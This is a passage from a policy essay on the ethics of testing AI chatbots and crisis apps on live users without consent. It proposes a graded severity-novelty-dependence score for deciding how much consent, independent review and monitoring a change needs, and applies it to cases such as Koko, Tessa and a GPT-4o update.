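Participants also planned shared research infrastructure and a continually updated review of the evidence. Policy groups promised to work with psychologists on frameworks for safety testing.

Consent to live testing is not one of the seven areas, although any framework for safety testing will have to address it. The coalition also mixes research with campaigning. It launched in February 2026 as the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, and its partners included groups that lobby for regulation, such as Fairplay (2026). This does not make its research wrong, but outsiders should be able to check it. The coalition's request for people's experiences with AI is a good example of voluntary research. It is anonymous, open only to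 adults, and takes 10 to 15 minutes. People with dramatic stories are more likely to answer, so the responses cannot show how common harm is.

Researchers can also study chatbots without experimenting on a live service. *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation* (Masiello, 2025) suggests enrolling volunteers and asking them to donate their chat logs, which many chatbots let users export. Masiello, whose firm works for several AI companies, argues that this is easier than with social media because a chat involves only one user. That is mostly right, but people in distress write a great deal about their partners and parents. *Public Discourse Sandbox* (2025), which discusses the Zurich experiment, presents a separate platform for research on conversations between people and AI. Volunteers there may behave differently from people on Reddit, but they know they are on a research platform.

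### Cost, delay and the risk that companies stop testing

Review need not be expensive. If an independent board charged $10,000 to review a test on the crisis app from the first section, which has 20,000 users a month, the review would cost 50 cents per monthly user. The pilot and trials described above suggest that approval can take about four weeks. Consultation on the scale of the sedative trial would take far longer than many companies keep a model in use, so a crisis app would need a standing panel it can consult within days.

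The more serious danger is that companies will stop testing and release each new model to everyone, which is Meyer's main complaint about public hostility to A/B tests. A rule that applies only to experiments encourages this, so the duties should depend on the change itself, whether or not it is tested. A new model that is too risky to test on half the users without their consent is also too risky to release to all of them untested.

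Companies may also keep testing but stop publishing. Masiello notes that they have little reason to share data with researchers who may criticise their products, and a bad result could help people who sue them. If only published studies needed review, companies would have another reason not to publish. They should instead have to register any serious test before it starts and publish a short summary afterwards, whatever the result. In return, regulators could offer limited protection of the kind Calo had in mind, but not to a company that found serious harm and carried on.

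### A graded standard

A sensible standard would focus on dangerous tests and leave trivial ones alone. Wallace argues that a company's obligations should increase with its product's effect on people, whatever the company calls the product. Critics reply that these products are not therapy and that clinical rules could make cheap, useful tools harder to get. Scaling the obligations would address much of that objection, because a breathing exercise would carry very few.

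One way to do this is to score each change from 0 to 2 on three questions:

- **Severity.** What is the worst harm that could plausibly result? Annoyance scores 0, passing distress 1, and death, injury or lasting illness 2.
- **Novelty.** How different is the new version from what the company has already tested on similar people? No real difference scores 0, a modest change 1, and a new model, feature or group of users 2.
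- **Dependence.** How easily could users get help elsewhere? Easily scores 0, with some difficulty 1, and hardly at all 2.

The total is

severity × (novelty + dependence),

which runs from 0 to 8. Multiplying by severity means that a harmless change scores 0 even on a crisis line.

| Score | Consent | Review | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A public notice that the service runs tests | None | The usual checks |
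| 1 to 3 | A one-line choice with an equal fallback, and an explanation afterwards | An internal panel with at least one outside member | A count of specified harms and a sample of conversations |
| 4 to 8 | Full informed consent, given outside a crisis | An independent IRB and a panel with lived experience | Independent monitors with power to stop the test, a stopping rule and a published result |

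Skipping the test would not change the score. A change that scored 4 or more would have to pass a test before going to everyone. A company could still make an urgent safety fix and have it reviewed afterwards, as OpenAI needed to do when it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

Applied to the earlier cases, the scores might look like this:

| Change | Severity | Novelty | Dependence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
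| Facebook hides cheerful posts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Koko adds prewritten messages after the crisis lines, 2017 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Zurich's AI poses as an abuse survivor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Koko puts the hotline number after an exercise, 2022 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| OpenAI updates GPT-4o | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Cass adds generative answers to Tessa | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Koko's two trials get different scores because in 2022 a suicidal person who gave up halfway through the exercise might never have seen the crisis line number. Moving the number to the first screen would have lowered the severity to 1 and the score to 3. The standard is useful in this respect because a company can get a better score by making a test safer.

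### The crisis app and the disputed thresholds

The crisis app's new model scores 2 on every question, so its total is 8. The company would have to invite users at sign-up or in a calm week, keep everyone else on the old model, and get approval from an independent board.

If 10% of the app's 20,000 monthly users agree, and different people write in each month, the company would have 2,000 volunteers a month. It could begin by comparing how often the two models give dangerous replies. This would take about 280 people if the new model doubles the old model's 13% rate, and recruiting them would take about four days. If each person sends and receives 20 messages altogether, clinicians would need about 16 hours to read all 5,600 at ten seconds each. If the results were good, the company could move on to larger stages with a stopping rule. A stage in which 10,000 volunteers all used the new model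 would take five months. Comparing their rate of serious harm with the old model's known rate would give the company about a 78% chance of detecting a doubling. A randomised comparison of the two models with a similar chance of detecting a doubling would need about 47,000 people and take almost two years.

Whether five months is too long depends on what the company already knows. About one in 1,000 users of the old model later suffer serious harm, or 20 people a month. If the new model doubles that rate, releasing it to everyone now would cause about 100 extra cases in five months. If it halves the rate, waiting would mean about 50 cases that the new model would have prevented. If those were the only two possibilities, waiting would reduce harm on average only if the new model had more than a one in three chance of being worse. A company with strong results from the first stage could reasonably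 argue for a shorter wait, but its monitors should make that decision, because the company has money at stake.

The dependence score is hard to set for general chatbots. Most people who use ChatGPT could easily get help elsewhere, which would give the GPT-4o update a score of 2 × (1 + 0) = 2 and require only a one-line choice. Scoring the update for the users who depend on ChatGPT most gives 6 and requires full consent. The higher score seems right for changes to how a chatbot responds to emotions, since the most dependent users are most at risk from them. It would be excessive for a change that only affects how the chatbot writes code.

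People will also disagree about how likely a harm must be to count as plausible. If the threshold were one user in 100,000, a harm that just met it would affect one user of the crisis app every five months, but 12,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. A threshold based on the total number of people harmed would put much heavier duties on large companies. They can afford it, but a small company's users are just as entitled to protection, so the standard probably needs thresholds for both the rate of harm and the total.

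A test of two approved opening messages for the crisis app is harder to score than it looks. If experienced counsellors think both are safe, the severity is arguably 0 and the company need not ask anyone. If one of them might put off a suicidal person, the severity is 2 and, with no novelty but complete dependence, the score rises to 4. The company should not make this judgement alone. An outside member of its review panel could check a random sample of the tests the company scored at 0.

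Starting with adults is the cautious choice, but many of Koko's users are teenagers, and a model that has proved safe for 30-year-olds may not be safe for them. Requiring a parent's permission would exclude the teenagers who are most afraid of their parents finding out. Letting 16- and 17-year-olds consent for themselves, as the ethics committee for ED ESSI did, seems a reasonable next step once the adult results are good. If a service cannot get a parent's permission for a younger child, it should keep the child on the version it knows best and show them how to reach a person.
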